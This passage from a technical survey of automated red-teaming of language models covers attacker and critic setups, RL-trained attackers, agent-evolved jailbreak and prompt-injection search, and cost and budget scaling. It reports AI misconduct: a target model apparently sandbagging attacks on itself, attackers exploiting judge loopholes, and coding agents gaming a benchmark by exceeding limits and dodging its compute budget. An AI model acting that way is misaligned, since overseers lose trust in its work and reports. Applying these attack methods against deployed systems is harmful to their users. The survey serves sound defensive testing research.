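| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
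| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target was the better critic because its session still contained the instructions, tool results and reasoning that had led to the failure. An agent may ignore an injected instruction because it recognised it, because a higher-level instruction took priority, or because it never opened the file. The final output looks the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different change to the attack. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the target's context, its criticism became less useful and attack success fell by 6 to 17 points. An outside attacker usually can't question the target's session like this, but the resulting attacks are still ordinary inputs, so they show a developer real weaknesses.

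The target was a poor proposer partly because it refused. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when the target had to write the next attack against itself. With GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, an agent framework, the share rose from about 0% to 84%. But GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework refused in only 3.6% of tasks, and the success rate of direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. In these cases, the model wrote weaker attacks than its own diagnosis would have allowed. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but they don't claim to have shown intent.

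A developer who asks a model to attack itself in a single session could therefore measure a 46% success rate when a better setup with the same model would give 63%. The model would look more robust only because, as the attacker, it refused or made weak attempts. Counting refusals would not detect the weak attempts.

The effect looks smaller in a follow-up with GPT-5.5, a newer model. The best arrangement in all four settings was again to have the target act as critic while a separate session wrote the attacks. Having the target also write the attacks did 2 to 11 points worse, but in three of the four settings it still did better than using separate sessions for both jobs. For GPT-5.5, moving the criticism into the target's session may matter more than moving the attack writing out of it.

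### Training the attacker

Prompting leaves the attacker's weights unchanged, so whatever it learns lasts only as long as its conversation history. In 2022, Perez and colleagues introduced the alternative of training the attacker. They first had a language model write test questions without further training, then trained it on questions that had worked, and finally used reinforcement learning with a classifier's score as the reward.

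If x is the prompt that the attacker writes and y is the target's reply, this kind of training maximises the average of

R(y) − β × log(π(x) / π₀(x)).

R(y) is the judge's score. π(x) is the attacker's current probability of generating x, and π₀(x) is its probability before training. The second term penalizes moving away from the original model, which keeps the prompts fluent. Its strength, β, also controls how varied the attacks remain. Perez and colleagues used such a penalty.

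The best attacker under this formula writes each prompt with probability proportional to π₀(x) × e^(R/β). Suppose the original model uses role play half the time and slang half the time, and role play succeeds 60% of the time and slang 50%. With β = 0.1, the trained attacker uses role play in 73% of its prompts. With β = 0.02, it does so in more than 99%. With no penalty it stops using slang, so the tester would never learn that slang works nearly as well. This loss of variety is called mode collapse, and it follows from the objective even if the training works perfectly.

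Ziakas and colleagues avoid it by training ten separate attackers, one for each of the styles in *Rainbow Teaming*. Each attacker is a small add-on to the same 7B model. During a test, the search chooses among them with a formula like GPTFuzzer's, and any style it doesn't choose remains available. The choices also show which styles a target is most vulnerable to.

The other approach is to reward the attacker for variety. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) added a reward for prompts that differ from a set of reference attacks. In one configuration, this made attacks more varied and more successful on new goals. In the configuration that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and produced a very poor attacker. They weighted both rewards equally and lacked the computing resources to try other weights,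 so the collapse suggests a need for careful tuning more than it counts against the idea.

### Rewards that teach the wrong thing

An attacker trained on a judge's score will find the judge's loopholes, as a token search does. Padmakumar and colleagues first trained each attacker on a single goal, with a simple program as the judge. When the goal was to elicit malicious code, the program checked only whether the reply contained code, so the attacker learned to ask for a vague, harmless-sounding script, which nearly always passed. Other attackers repeated an example from their instructions.

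This happened much less when the researchers trained one attacker on many goals at once. A large language model wrote five yes-or-no questions for each goal, and a judge model used them to score the replies. Badly formatted attacks got −0.2, failed attacks got 0 and successful ones got 1. A trick that satisfies the questions for one goal is less likely to satisfy the questions for other goals.

Strong targets cause the opposite problem, because the attacker may get no reward to learn from. Padmakumar et al. and Ziakas et al. both use versions of GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of attacks and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attack in the group fails, all the differences are zero and the attacker learns nothing. With eight attacks per group and a 1% chance of success for each, every attack fails in 92% of groups.

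### Generators trained on found suffixes

A tester can also train a model on the results of another search. AmpleGCG trains a language model on suffixes from greedy coordinate gradient, and AdvPrompter alternates between searching for readable suffixes and training on the ones it finds. After training, either model can generate a suffix for a new request in seconds, without gradients from the target.

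Both depend on how similar the new target is to the models used in training. In figures that Ziakas and colleagues quote, AdvPrompter succeeded within ten attempts on 87.5% of requests against Vicuna 7B but 7.7% against Llama 2 7B. An initial round of training on existing suffixes raised the Llama 2 figure to 46.1%. These rates come from phrase matching, so they may be too high.

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) gave AmpleGCG 512 attempts per request. It succeeded on 25% of new requests for Qwen2.5 7B, 7% for the 32B model and none for Llama 3 8B. Its learned suffixes were evidently too specific to older models. A generator like this is useful for quick repeated tests of similar models, but a low score on a new model may only mean the generator is out of date.

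### Goals that were not in the training data

A trained attacker's practical value depends on whether it can handle new goals. If it cannot, a tester has to train again for every new risk.

Padmakumar and colleagues trained an 8B attacker model mainly on goals about offensive content, then tested it on goals about code, such as recommending software packages that don't exist. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on the new ones, where another version of the attacker reached 38%. For some new goals, success peaked early in training and then fell, probably because the attacker was overfitting to the training goals.

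The method of Limbach and colleagues did better on a smaller jump, from 60 harmful requests to 40 different ones from the same benchmark. Their attacker is a diffusion language model, which fills in a prompt around the request. In each cycle it writes many prompts, the target answers them and a judge scores the answers. The method then forms pairs of a better prompt p⁺ and a worse prompt p⁻ and minimises

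−log σ(β × [log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of p⁺ and halves that of p⁻, the loss falls to 0.22. The next cycle starts from the improved attacker, which can now break requests that the previous one couldn't.

These are the success rates on the 40 new requests, with 512 attempts each:

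| Target model | PAIR | Diffusion attacker, untrained | Diffusion attacker, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| With circuit breakers | 12% | 25% | 72% |
| With circuit breakers and a filter | 0% | 20% | 57% |
| With latent adversarial training | 12% | 23% | 45% |
| With continuous adversarial training | 17% | 23% | 53% |

The last two targets had been trained on inputs chosen to make them fail. Against these, Jailbreak-R1, another trained attacker, was only 7 or 8 points behind, or three requests. The gap was much larger against the models with circuit breakers. Some of the new requests were also slightly easier than the training requests, since the untrained methods tended to do better on them too.

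The attacker was trained on scores from StrongREJECT, the same judge that counted these successes. One of the researchers therefore labelled a sample of flagged replies without knowing which attack had produced them. Judges had overestimated some success rates by up to 213%. After correction, the trained attacker still clearly beat the untrained one, so training had taught it more than how to fool the judge.

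Ziakas and colleagues separated training and test goals more strictly, by using two different datasets and removing similar requests. Against Llama 2 7B, their method succeeded on 69% of HarmBench requests within ten attempts and 83.5% within twenty. Its attackers had never interacted with Llama 2 before the test. Their training reward came from Llama Guard, which only checked whether the attacker's own prompt was unsafe. The method adapted to Llama 2 only through its choice of style during the test.

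### How much the choice of attacker matters

A more capable attacker should write better prompts, but the evidence for this is thin. Chao and colleagues compared three attackers in PAIR, with Vicuna 13B as the target:

| Attacker model | Attack success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three models by the researchers' own figures, but it did worst. They suggest that its safety training made it less likely to comply with requests to write attacks. It also had more trouble with the required output format, partly because the researchers could write the start of the open models' replies but not GPT-3.5's. The results therefore reflect compliance and formatting as well as attacking ability.

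A safety-trained model can still be a good attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues started with an 8B model that had also gone through safety training, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate on familiar goals by 51 points. That is more than twice the gap between the best and worst attackers in PAIR, though the tasks were different.

The attacker's instructions also affect how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker model and the PAIR loop fixed and ran 22,500 attacks with 45 sets of instructions. Naming a risk very broadly or very precisely worked better than naming it at a level in between. Instructions with examples had higher success rates, which fits the results from PAIR, and instructions that defined the harm had lower ones. The evidence for the effects of examples and definitions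 is weaker, because these came with five existing templates that also differed in other ways, whereas the researchers varied the risk and its precision directly. Two teams that both report using PAIR with the same attacker model may have run quite different tests, and Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results.

### Signs of a bad run

Attacker refusals are the easiest problem to detect. Suppose an attacker refuses to work on 40 of 100 requests and the search succeeds on 30 of the other 60. The success rate is 30% over all requests but 50% over those the search tested. Reporting both rates keeps the attacker's refusals from being counted as robustness in the target. The same applies to outputs that the software can't parse. If refusals are common, the tester can move the attack writing to a separate session or use a different attacker.

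An attacker model's weak attempts are harder to notice than its refusals. The tester can check for them by running the attacker against a model with known weaknesses, as with a token search.

Drift from the goal produces prompts that the target answers willingly but harmlessly. It can start before the attacker writes anything. Padmakumar and colleagues found that both their trained and untrained attackers scored 0% on some new goals because the model that prepared the instructions had changed the goal, so the attackers pursued a different goal from the one the judge checked. A judge that sees only the attacker's latest prompt can accept an answer to the wrong question, so it should always see the original request. If cooperative answers rise suddenly but confirmed failures don't, it is worth reading some of the prompts.

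Near-duplicate attacks make a search look more productive than it is, since a thousand successful prompts may contain only one idea. Zymet and colleagues block exact repeats of combinations that have already succeeded, but the attacker can still use close variants. Filters based on shared wording catch light edits but miss paraphrases. Padmakumar and colleagues instead turn each attack into an embedding and calculate the average similarity between pairs. They do this separately for each goal, since attacks with the same goal are similar simply because they share a subject. By this measure, the best of their trained attackers produced slightly less varied attacks than the untrained model but succeeded far more often.

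## Coding agents that rewrite the search algorithm

In the methods described so far, people wrote the search algorithm, and running it changed only the prompts or the attacker model. Since early 2026, researchers have also used coding agents to improve the algorithm itself. A coding agent is a language model that writes programs, runs them and reads the results. Much of this work follows *autoresearch*, a project Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small model and checks whether the model improved.

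This puts a second search around the first. Let M be a search program that takes a target output t and returns an input M(t). The inner search looks for an input with a low loss L. The outer search looks for

the program M that minimises the average of L(M(t)) over several targets t.

In the kettle example, the inner search replaces tokens until the model produces "Purple kettles sing". In the outer search, the coding agent changes how the program chooses replacements, runs the new version on several phrases and compares the final losses. Each trial takes a lot of compute because it runs the inner search to completion, but any later search can use the improved program.

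### Testing optimisers on random tokens

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to white-box token search. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 published methods, along with a script that tests any method with a fixed amount of computation. In each round, the agent used the earlier results to write a new optimiser (the program that lowers the loss), then ran it. The researchers could step in if the agent got stuck or started to cheat.

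The task was to make a model output ten random tokens, using a 15-token suffix and no other text. Success can be checked without a judge, as with the exact strings that Zou and colleagues used. There is also no refusal to overcome and no natural phrase to steer towards, so the loss mostly reflects the quality of the optimiser. To keep the comparison fair, Panfilov and colleagues removed most of the jailbreak-specific parts of the 33 methods, such as templates and judges.

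Each run had a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. On a 7B model this is enough to score nearly 300,000 candidates, slightly more than a standard run of greedy coordinate gradient. These are some of the average losses over five models, before any tuning:

| Method | Average loss per target token |
|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient with gradient scaling | 3.2 |
| TAO-Attack | 3.3 |
| Momentum (MAC) | 3.9 |
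| Several swaps per step | 3.9 |
| Screening with a draft model | 4.1 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 4.4 |
| ADC | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.2 |
| GBDA | 11.0 |
| PEZ | 11.2 |
| Random search | 12.3 |
| RAILS | 13.0 |
| BEAST | 13.6 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient with whole-response scoring | 16.0 |

The gradient scaling in the first row, called LSGM, adjusts the gradient as it passes back through the model's layers. *Claudini* calls this family of methods I-GCG, and uses the name MC-GCG for the I-GCG described earlier, which swaps several tokens at once.

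The methods without gradients did badly. Random search and RAILS made little progress from a loss of 11.9, which is what a model would have if it gave equal probability to each of 150,000 tokens. Yet random changes had nearly matched greedy coordinate gradient on Llama 2 jailbreaks with a similar number of candidates. The likely reason is that the gradient matters more when solutions are rare, and very few suffixes produce ten particular random tokens, while many can get a model to agree to a request. Whole-response scoring came last because it depends on a judge, which the researchers had replaced with a count of matching tokens. A low rank on this task is therefore poor evidence of how well a method works for jailbreaks.

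### The agent against Bayesian tuning

Some of these methods might have done badly only because of poor settings, so Panfilov and colleagues tuned the 25 best with Optuna, a Bayesian optimisation program that uses the results of earlier trials to predict which settings to try next. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen2.5 7B. The agent got 100 experiments in total, and when progress stalled it moved from Qwen to Llama 2 and then to Gemma.

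The agent beat the best tuned method by its sixth experiment. On new random targets for Qwen, the agent's best algorithm reached a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the tuned baseline. At exactly these losses, the model would produce all ten target tokens 7% of the time with this algorithm and once in about 44 billion tries with the baseline.

The results on individual models are less one-sided:

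| Target model | Agent's best algorithm | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 2.24 (gradient scaling, tuned) |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.49 | 3.05 (greedy coordinate gradient, tuned) |
| Gemma 7B | 2.33 | 2.44 (momentum, tuned) |
| Gemma 2 2B, held out | 1.41 | 0.27 (ADC, untuned) |
| Llama 3 8B, held out | 0.77 | 2.01 (gradient scaling, tuned) |

On Llama 2, untuned greedy coordinate gradient did slightly better than the agent's algorithm, which had a loss of 4.15, although the agent had spent 44 experiments on that model. Across all five models, the agent's algorithm had an average loss of 1.85, against 2.51 for the best single earlier method. Part of this lead may come from the agent developing its algorithm on three models, since Optuna tuned the earlier methods only on Qwen and its settings didn't always work as well on other models. For ADC, tuning lowered the loss on Qwen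 but raised the five-model average from 4.5 to 6.0.

### From random tokens to a hardened model

Panfilov and colleagues then tested the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The injected text had to make the model print one fixed, harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. On 50 new instructions, the agent's algorithm succeeded 100% of the time on the 70B version, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline. The agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection, so its improvements were not specific to random tokens.

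The researchers used a compressed copy of the 70B model and fed token IDs directly into it, so some of the suffixes may fail when someone enters them as text. Both choices favoured all the attacks, so neither explains the gap between 100% and 82%.

In a separate experiment on an OpenAI safety classifier, the agent's algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of new requests, while earlier methods succeeded on less than 50%. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov and colleagues gave these figures as 40% and at most 10%.

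### What the agents contributed

Most of the progress came from combining published methods and tuning the result. In the random-token run, the agent merged ADC with gradient scaling, which lowered the training loss on Qwen to 0.54 after tuning. Another merge and 46 variants that changed only settings lowered it to 0.12. The new ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima, such as changing tokens at random after a long stretch without improvement. The best version with this mechanism reached 0.37, which is worse than the 0.12 from merging and tuning.

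Kimi K2.6, a model from a different developer, independently found the same combination of ADC and gradient scaling and reached a test loss of 0.24. Other agents did worse. The best legitimate algorithm from GPT-5.5 scored 2.10, and the best from GLM-5.1 scored 3.64, worse than the tuned baseline.

The agents also depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. When Claude started with only greedy coordinate gradient, its best training loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03 instead of 1.06. Both agents still had internet access, and Claude used it to find the draft-model method and download a small model for it. An agent with no access to published work might have done even worse.

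### How the agents gamed the benchmark

While working on OpenAI's classifier, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the test. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one. The last trick gets around the computing budget, because each run builds on earlier ones. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but performance on held-out targets didn't improve, because a stored suffix or a lucky starting point helps only with the target it came from.

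Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that held-out targets did not expose. The suffix had 15 positions and the target only ten tokens, so the program could place the target itself in the starting suffix. This works for any target, and the program had the lowest test loss, 0.04. Panfilov and colleagues recognised the shortcut, told the agent to stop using it and left it out of the main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign, the shortcut version did worse than the best tuned baseline. A tester who lets an agent improve a search therefore needs to test the result on a different task as well as on new targets, and should read the winning program.

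### AutoRISE: evolving an attack program

A coding agent can also improve searches that see only a model's replies. In the method of Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, Claude edits a program that writes jailbreak prompts. The program contains templates, the rules for combining them and the rules for choosing which target gets which prompt. After each edit, a separate script that the agent can't change runs the program for five minutes. Three judge models vote on each response, and the script computes

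score = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + risks covered + targets covered).

The agent keeps an edit if it raises the score and otherwise restores the previous version. It also sees which techniques worked on which targets and why the judges rejected a response, so it can form a hypothesis before the next edit.

Gautam and colleagues tested how much freedom the agent needs by running three versions for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. In the last 13 rounds, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numbers, 64% when it could also add templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. However, they ran each version only once, on one target, and the best single round was almost as good with templates (83%) as with full rewriting (85%).

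For the final comparison, the researchers collected 200 successful prompts from a run against four models and sent them to five models that the run had not used. They succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for the best baseline. But the baselines were fixed sets of prompts, not adapted to the target, and some were just lists of harmful requests. The average also includes GPT-4.1 mini, which is closely related to a model used in development. Without it, the figures are 28.0% and 19.5%.

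In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison. They let several methods search for attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, then froze what each method had learned and allowed it one attempt on each new task. AutoRISE's program succeeded 32.8% of the time, less than a percentage point ahead of a simpler method that stores successful attacks. The attacks that came with the benchmarks, which people had written for the specific tasks, averaged 37.0% without any search.

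Mao and colleagues' method reached 47.0%. Its agent must state why an attack should work before trying it, and keeps only explanations that several tests confirm. Removing the component that audits these explanations barely changed the success rate during the search (from 74.0% to 72.5%), but lowered it by 17.8 points on new tasks.

### AgenticRed: evolving whole systems

*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to design complete red-teaming systems, including the attacker's instructions, the critics, the memory and the order in which they run. The search starts with an archive of two hand-built systems. In each of ten generations, GPT-5 writes three new systems and tests them on 16 requests. The best of the three is then tested on 50 requests and joins the archive.

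Yuan and colleagues held out part of HarmBench, two other sets of requests and all commercial models. The best systems succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests for Llama 2 7B and 98% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 60% and 88% for Adversarial Reasoning, the best earlier method they compared. The system developed on Llama 2 also succeeded on 100% of requests for GPT-5.1 and 88% for GPT-5.2. But they copied the baseline figures for the commercial models from another paper, so the methods may have had different budgets and test conditions.

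The 96% may also be too high. The generated systems can consult the HarmBench judge during an attack and stop as soon as it accepts a response, so each additional attempt is another chance for the judge to accept a failed attack by mistake. In a human check of 200 responses, the judge accepted 25% of those that most reviewers considered failed attacks. On a different judge's scale from 0 to 1, the responses from Llama 2 averaged 0.58, compared with 0.12 for AutoDAN-Turbo, so the improvement was not due only to the first judge.

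As in *Claudini*, the results depended on the starting library. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger of the two initial systems, the search stopped improving after the second generation. The designs also became repetitive, with all ten generations using attack templates and the crossover and mutation steps of genetic search.

### Learning how agents should work together

AgenticRed settles a system's design before testing it. *Learning to Coordinate* (Xing, Dai et al., November 2026) introduced a method that keeps changing the design while the system works on a request. A controller model reads a record of what each agent received and can add missing connections between agents. For example, if one agent's useful review of a failed prompt never reaches the agent writing the next prompt, the controller can connect the two. It can also revise an agent's instructions, leave the system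 alone, or lock the design to avoid the overhead of further editing.

To train the controller, Xing and colleagues tried different decisions from the same starting point, ran each decision five times, and kept examples in which one decision reliably gave better results or used fewer resources. The training requests came from a different dataset, and none overlapped with the test requests. The tests used 159 requests from HarmBench and 60 from another benchmark.

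The baselines included PAIR, AgenticRed and EvoSynth, which evolves attack programs. All methods had the same attacker model, judge and limit of eight million tokens per request. With Mixtral as the attacker and Llama 3.1 70B as the target, the results were:

| Method | HarmBench | Separate 60 requests | Million tokens per HarmBench request |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 68.5% | 68.3% | 2.45 |
| AgenticRed | 82.5% | 81.2% | 5.60 |
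| EvoSynth | 83.1% | 81.7% | 5.20 |
| Learned coordination | 84.5% | 84.5% | 3.35 |

The 1.4-point lead over EvoSynth on HarmBench is about seven of 477 runs, and Xing and colleagues don't report error margins. The reduction in token use, about a third, is much clearer and appears with all three attacker models and both targets they tested. AgenticRed's lead over PAIR is also smaller with equal budgets. It was 14 points here and 16.5 points on GPT-5.4, but almost 50 points on GPT-5.2 in the comparison with copied figures.

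### A minimum test for defences

Panfilov and colleagues argue that developers of a new defence should have to test it with a coding agent that improves the attack. If the defence fails, they write, "its robustness claims are not credible". They base this on the established principle that a defence should be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for that specific defence. Agents make these attacks much easier to develop. On Meta-SecAlign, the best published methods would have missed 18% of the failures even after extensive tuning.

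Most research groups can afford these runs. The Claude runs used a $200 subscription and five A100 graphics cards. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, or roughly 32 hours for 100 experiments, and used 260 million tokens. Two complete runs of AutoRISE cost $116 in total, and one run of AgenticRed cost $500 to $1,000, mostly for graphics cards.

*Heads of Security* (2026), for example, tested its own defence against prompt injection with a *Claudini* loop driven by GPT-5.6 Sol, which could read the target model's weights and the defence's internal values. The researchers ranked algorithms mainly by whether the target carried out the attacker's command, and used the loss only to separate algorithms that never succeeded. They converted each suffix to text before testing it, which avoids the problem with token numbers. They also hid 100 test cases from the agent until they had chosen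 an algorithm, and used those cases only once. The successful line of algorithms started from one that Kimi K2.6 had found, so published results can make later tests stronger.

A defence that survives such a test may still be weak. The result depends on the agent and its library, and a developer who used GLM-5.1 might have got a weaker attack than tuning alone provides. Given the losses on Llama 2, the tester should run the established methods alongside the agent's new ones. Testing with an agent that improves token suffixes also reveals little about how the defence handles fluent prompts or long conversations, which need their own searches.

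A simpler adaptive test can expose many weak defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to improve injected text with few queries. Of the ten defences it covers, five had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on an agent running GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attack got past four of those five. The exception was Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use. When software blocks an action regardless of the model's output, a better optimiser doesn't help, so the tester has to look for mistakes in the rules.

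## Measuring and comparing the cost of a search

Researchers report the cost of a search in queries, minutes, dollars or tokens, and a method that uses little of one can use a lot of another. Queries are the most common unit and the easiest to misread.

In greedy coordinate gradient, a query is one forward pass that scores a candidate, and the software can score hundreds of candidates in one batch. In PAIR, each query requires the target model to generate a full answer, one token at a time, as well as a call to the attacker model and a call to the judge.

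### PAIR against greedy coordinate gradient

Chao and colleagues ran an early comparison of the two methods on 100 harmful requests, with Llama Guard as the judge:

| Target model | PAIR: success rate | PAIR: queries per success | Greedy coordinate gradient: success rate | Greedy coordinate gradient: queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10 | 56% | 256,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56 | 2% | 256,000 |

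On Vicuna, PAIR appears to be 25,600 times as efficient as greedy coordinate gradient. Some of this gap comes from how queries were counted. PAIR stopped at its first success, while greedy coordinate gradient ran all 500 steps every time, so a suffix that worked after 50 steps still counted as 256,000 queries.

"Queries per success" is also an average over successful runs only. If every failed PAIR run used its full 90 queries, the true cost of a success on Llama 2 was

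(4 × 56 + 96 × 90) / 4 = 2,216 queries,

about 40 times the number in the table. On Vicuna, where few runs failed, the same correction gives 22 queries instead of 10.

Leaving out failed runs can reverse a comparison between targets. PAIR succeeded on only 3% of requests on Claude Instant, against 48% on GPT-4. With failed runs included, each success took about 2,900 queries on Claude Instant and 120 on GPT-4. With failed runs left out, the figures are 13.7 and 23.7, which makes Claude Instant look like the easier target.

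### Counting operations

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication, and the number of operations doesn't depend on the hardware. Boreiko and colleagues use a standard approximation for a forward pass:

operations = 2 × tokens × parameters.

They count a backward pass as two forward passes, and they include the attacker model and the judge. For greedy coordinate gradient on a model with 7 billion parameters, with about 100 tokens per candidate, a full run takes

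500 steps × 512 candidates × 2 × 100 tokens × 7 billion ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Computing the gradients adds less than 1%.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for PAIR. Chao and colleagues limited replies to 150 tokens, and the other token counts here are assumptions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens per query | Operations per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (Mixtral) | 13 billion | 1,700 | 4.4 × 10¹³ |
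| Judge (Llama Guard) | 7 billion | 500 | 0.7 × 10¹³ |
| Target | 7 billion | 300 | 0.4 × 10¹³ |

One PAIR query therefore takes about as much computation as 40 queries of greedy coordinate gradient, and the target model accounts for only 8% of it. A full PAIR run of 90 queries takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations. A full run of greedy coordinate gradient takes 70 times as many operations, although it makes 2,800 times as many queries.

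This estimate depends heavily on the attacker. Mixtral uses only some of its parameters for each token, and counting all 56 billion that Chao and colleagues list would reduce the gap from 70 times to about 20 times.

The formula also doesn't fully capture the computation or time a search takes. As Wang and colleagues note, part of a model's computation grows with the square of the input length, so the formula underestimates the computation needed for injections into long documents. It overestimates the computation when a search reuses earlier results. An operation usually takes longer when a model writes a reply than when it scores a batch of candidates, because writing one token at a time leaves much of the hardware idle.

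### Time, memory and money

Chao and colleagues report that PAIR took an average of 34 seconds on Vicuna 13B, while greedy coordinate gradient took 1.8 hours on an Nvidia A100, about 190 times as long. The hardware wasn't equal, because PAIR's time depends on the servers of the companies that ran the models. Running times also vary between implementations. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that one run of greedy coordinate gradient takes 20 minutes on a 7B model with the same type of card. Vicuna 13B is less than twice as large, so model size explains only part of the difference.

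Memory determines whether a search can run at all. For a document of 32,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues reduced the memory required from 264 to 66 gigabytes. The original search would need at least four 80-gigabyte graphics cards, while the reduced-memory version fits on one.

PAIR cost $0.026 per request in API fees. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, running greedy coordinate gradient for 1.8 hours costs $3.60, or about 140 times as much. These figures go out of date quickly because prices change.

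The number of queries matters to a tester who depends on someone else's interface, because the provider may limit or monitor use. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach and colleagues report that OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red teaming. A developer testing its own model doesn't face these restrictions.

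A developer who wants to repair a model should also calculate the cost per distinct failure. Suppose two searches cost $100 each. The first finds 50 successful prompts that exploit two weaknesses, and the second finds 10 that exploit five. The first search costs $2 per successful prompt and $50 per distinct failure, while the second costs $10 and $20. This measure requires a rule for deciding when two prompts exploit the same weakness, and the labor of applying it is part of the cost.

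### Success as a function of budget

Real successes add up over repeated attempts in the same way as judge errors. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, a search needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. With p = 0.01 it needs 230, and with p = 0.001 it needs 2,302.

A tester who has stored M attempts on a request, k of them successful, can calculate the success rate for any smaller budget without running the search again. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses an exact formula for the chance that n attempts drawn at random from the M include a success:

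1 − C(M − k, n) / C(M, n),

where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from M. With two successes among ten stored attempts, a budget of three would succeed 53% of the time. The first success comes on average at attempt (M + 1)/(k + 1), or 3.7 in this example.

Both formulas are misleading if the attempts aren't really different. A model that uses greedy decoding gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, so 1,000 repeats amount to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts and reporting the median. In its main tests, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A high ratio rules out exact repeats, but replies with different wording can still come from the same idea.

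### Why Best-of-N improves slowly

Best-of-N randomly varies a request, for example by changing its capitalization, and sends each version to the target until a judge flags a reply. It doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones, so it shows what a larger budget can achieve without a better search.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench and checked all flagged replies by hand. With 100 variations of each request, it succeeded on 41% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rising to 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 variations cost $9 and succeeded on 50% of requests, while 10,000 reached 89%. They counted any relevant harmful information as a success, even if the answer was incomplete.

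They fitted the success rate after N variations with a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b).

The two results for Claude imply b ≈ 0.28, so using ten times as many variations multiplies the left-hand side by about 0.53. By this formula, 100,000 variations would succeed on about 88% of requests, only ten percentage points more than 10,000 variations achieved.

Failures disappear much more slowly than the formula for independent attempts would suggest because some requests are much harder than others. The following example uses two test sets with the same average p. Every request in the first has p = 0.028, while the second is split equally among requests with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

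| Attempts per request | Equal difficulty | Unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 91% |

In the second test set, each tenfold increase in the budget breaks roughly another quarter of the requests. Success on each request still follows the formula for independent attempts, but the average success rate rises slowly because the remaining requests are increasingly hard.

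Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved when the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts follows a power law. Each request has some probability p of being broken by a single attempt. After n attempts, the search has broken most requests with p well above 1/n and few with p well below it. If the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the unbroken share falls in proportion to n^(−b). With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the unbroken share.

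In the data from Best-of-N, failures on each request fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, and the averages across requests followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the budget, leaving no very hard requests to slow the average's decline.

The very hard requests are also the most difficult to measure. If p = 0.003, there is still a 5% chance that all 1,000 attempts at a request will fail, and a tester who sees no successes can't tell that request apart from one that never succeeds. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution of p to all requests, including those without successes. In tests on artificial data, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the success curve.

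### Forecasting larger budgets

Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 variations to predict text results at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

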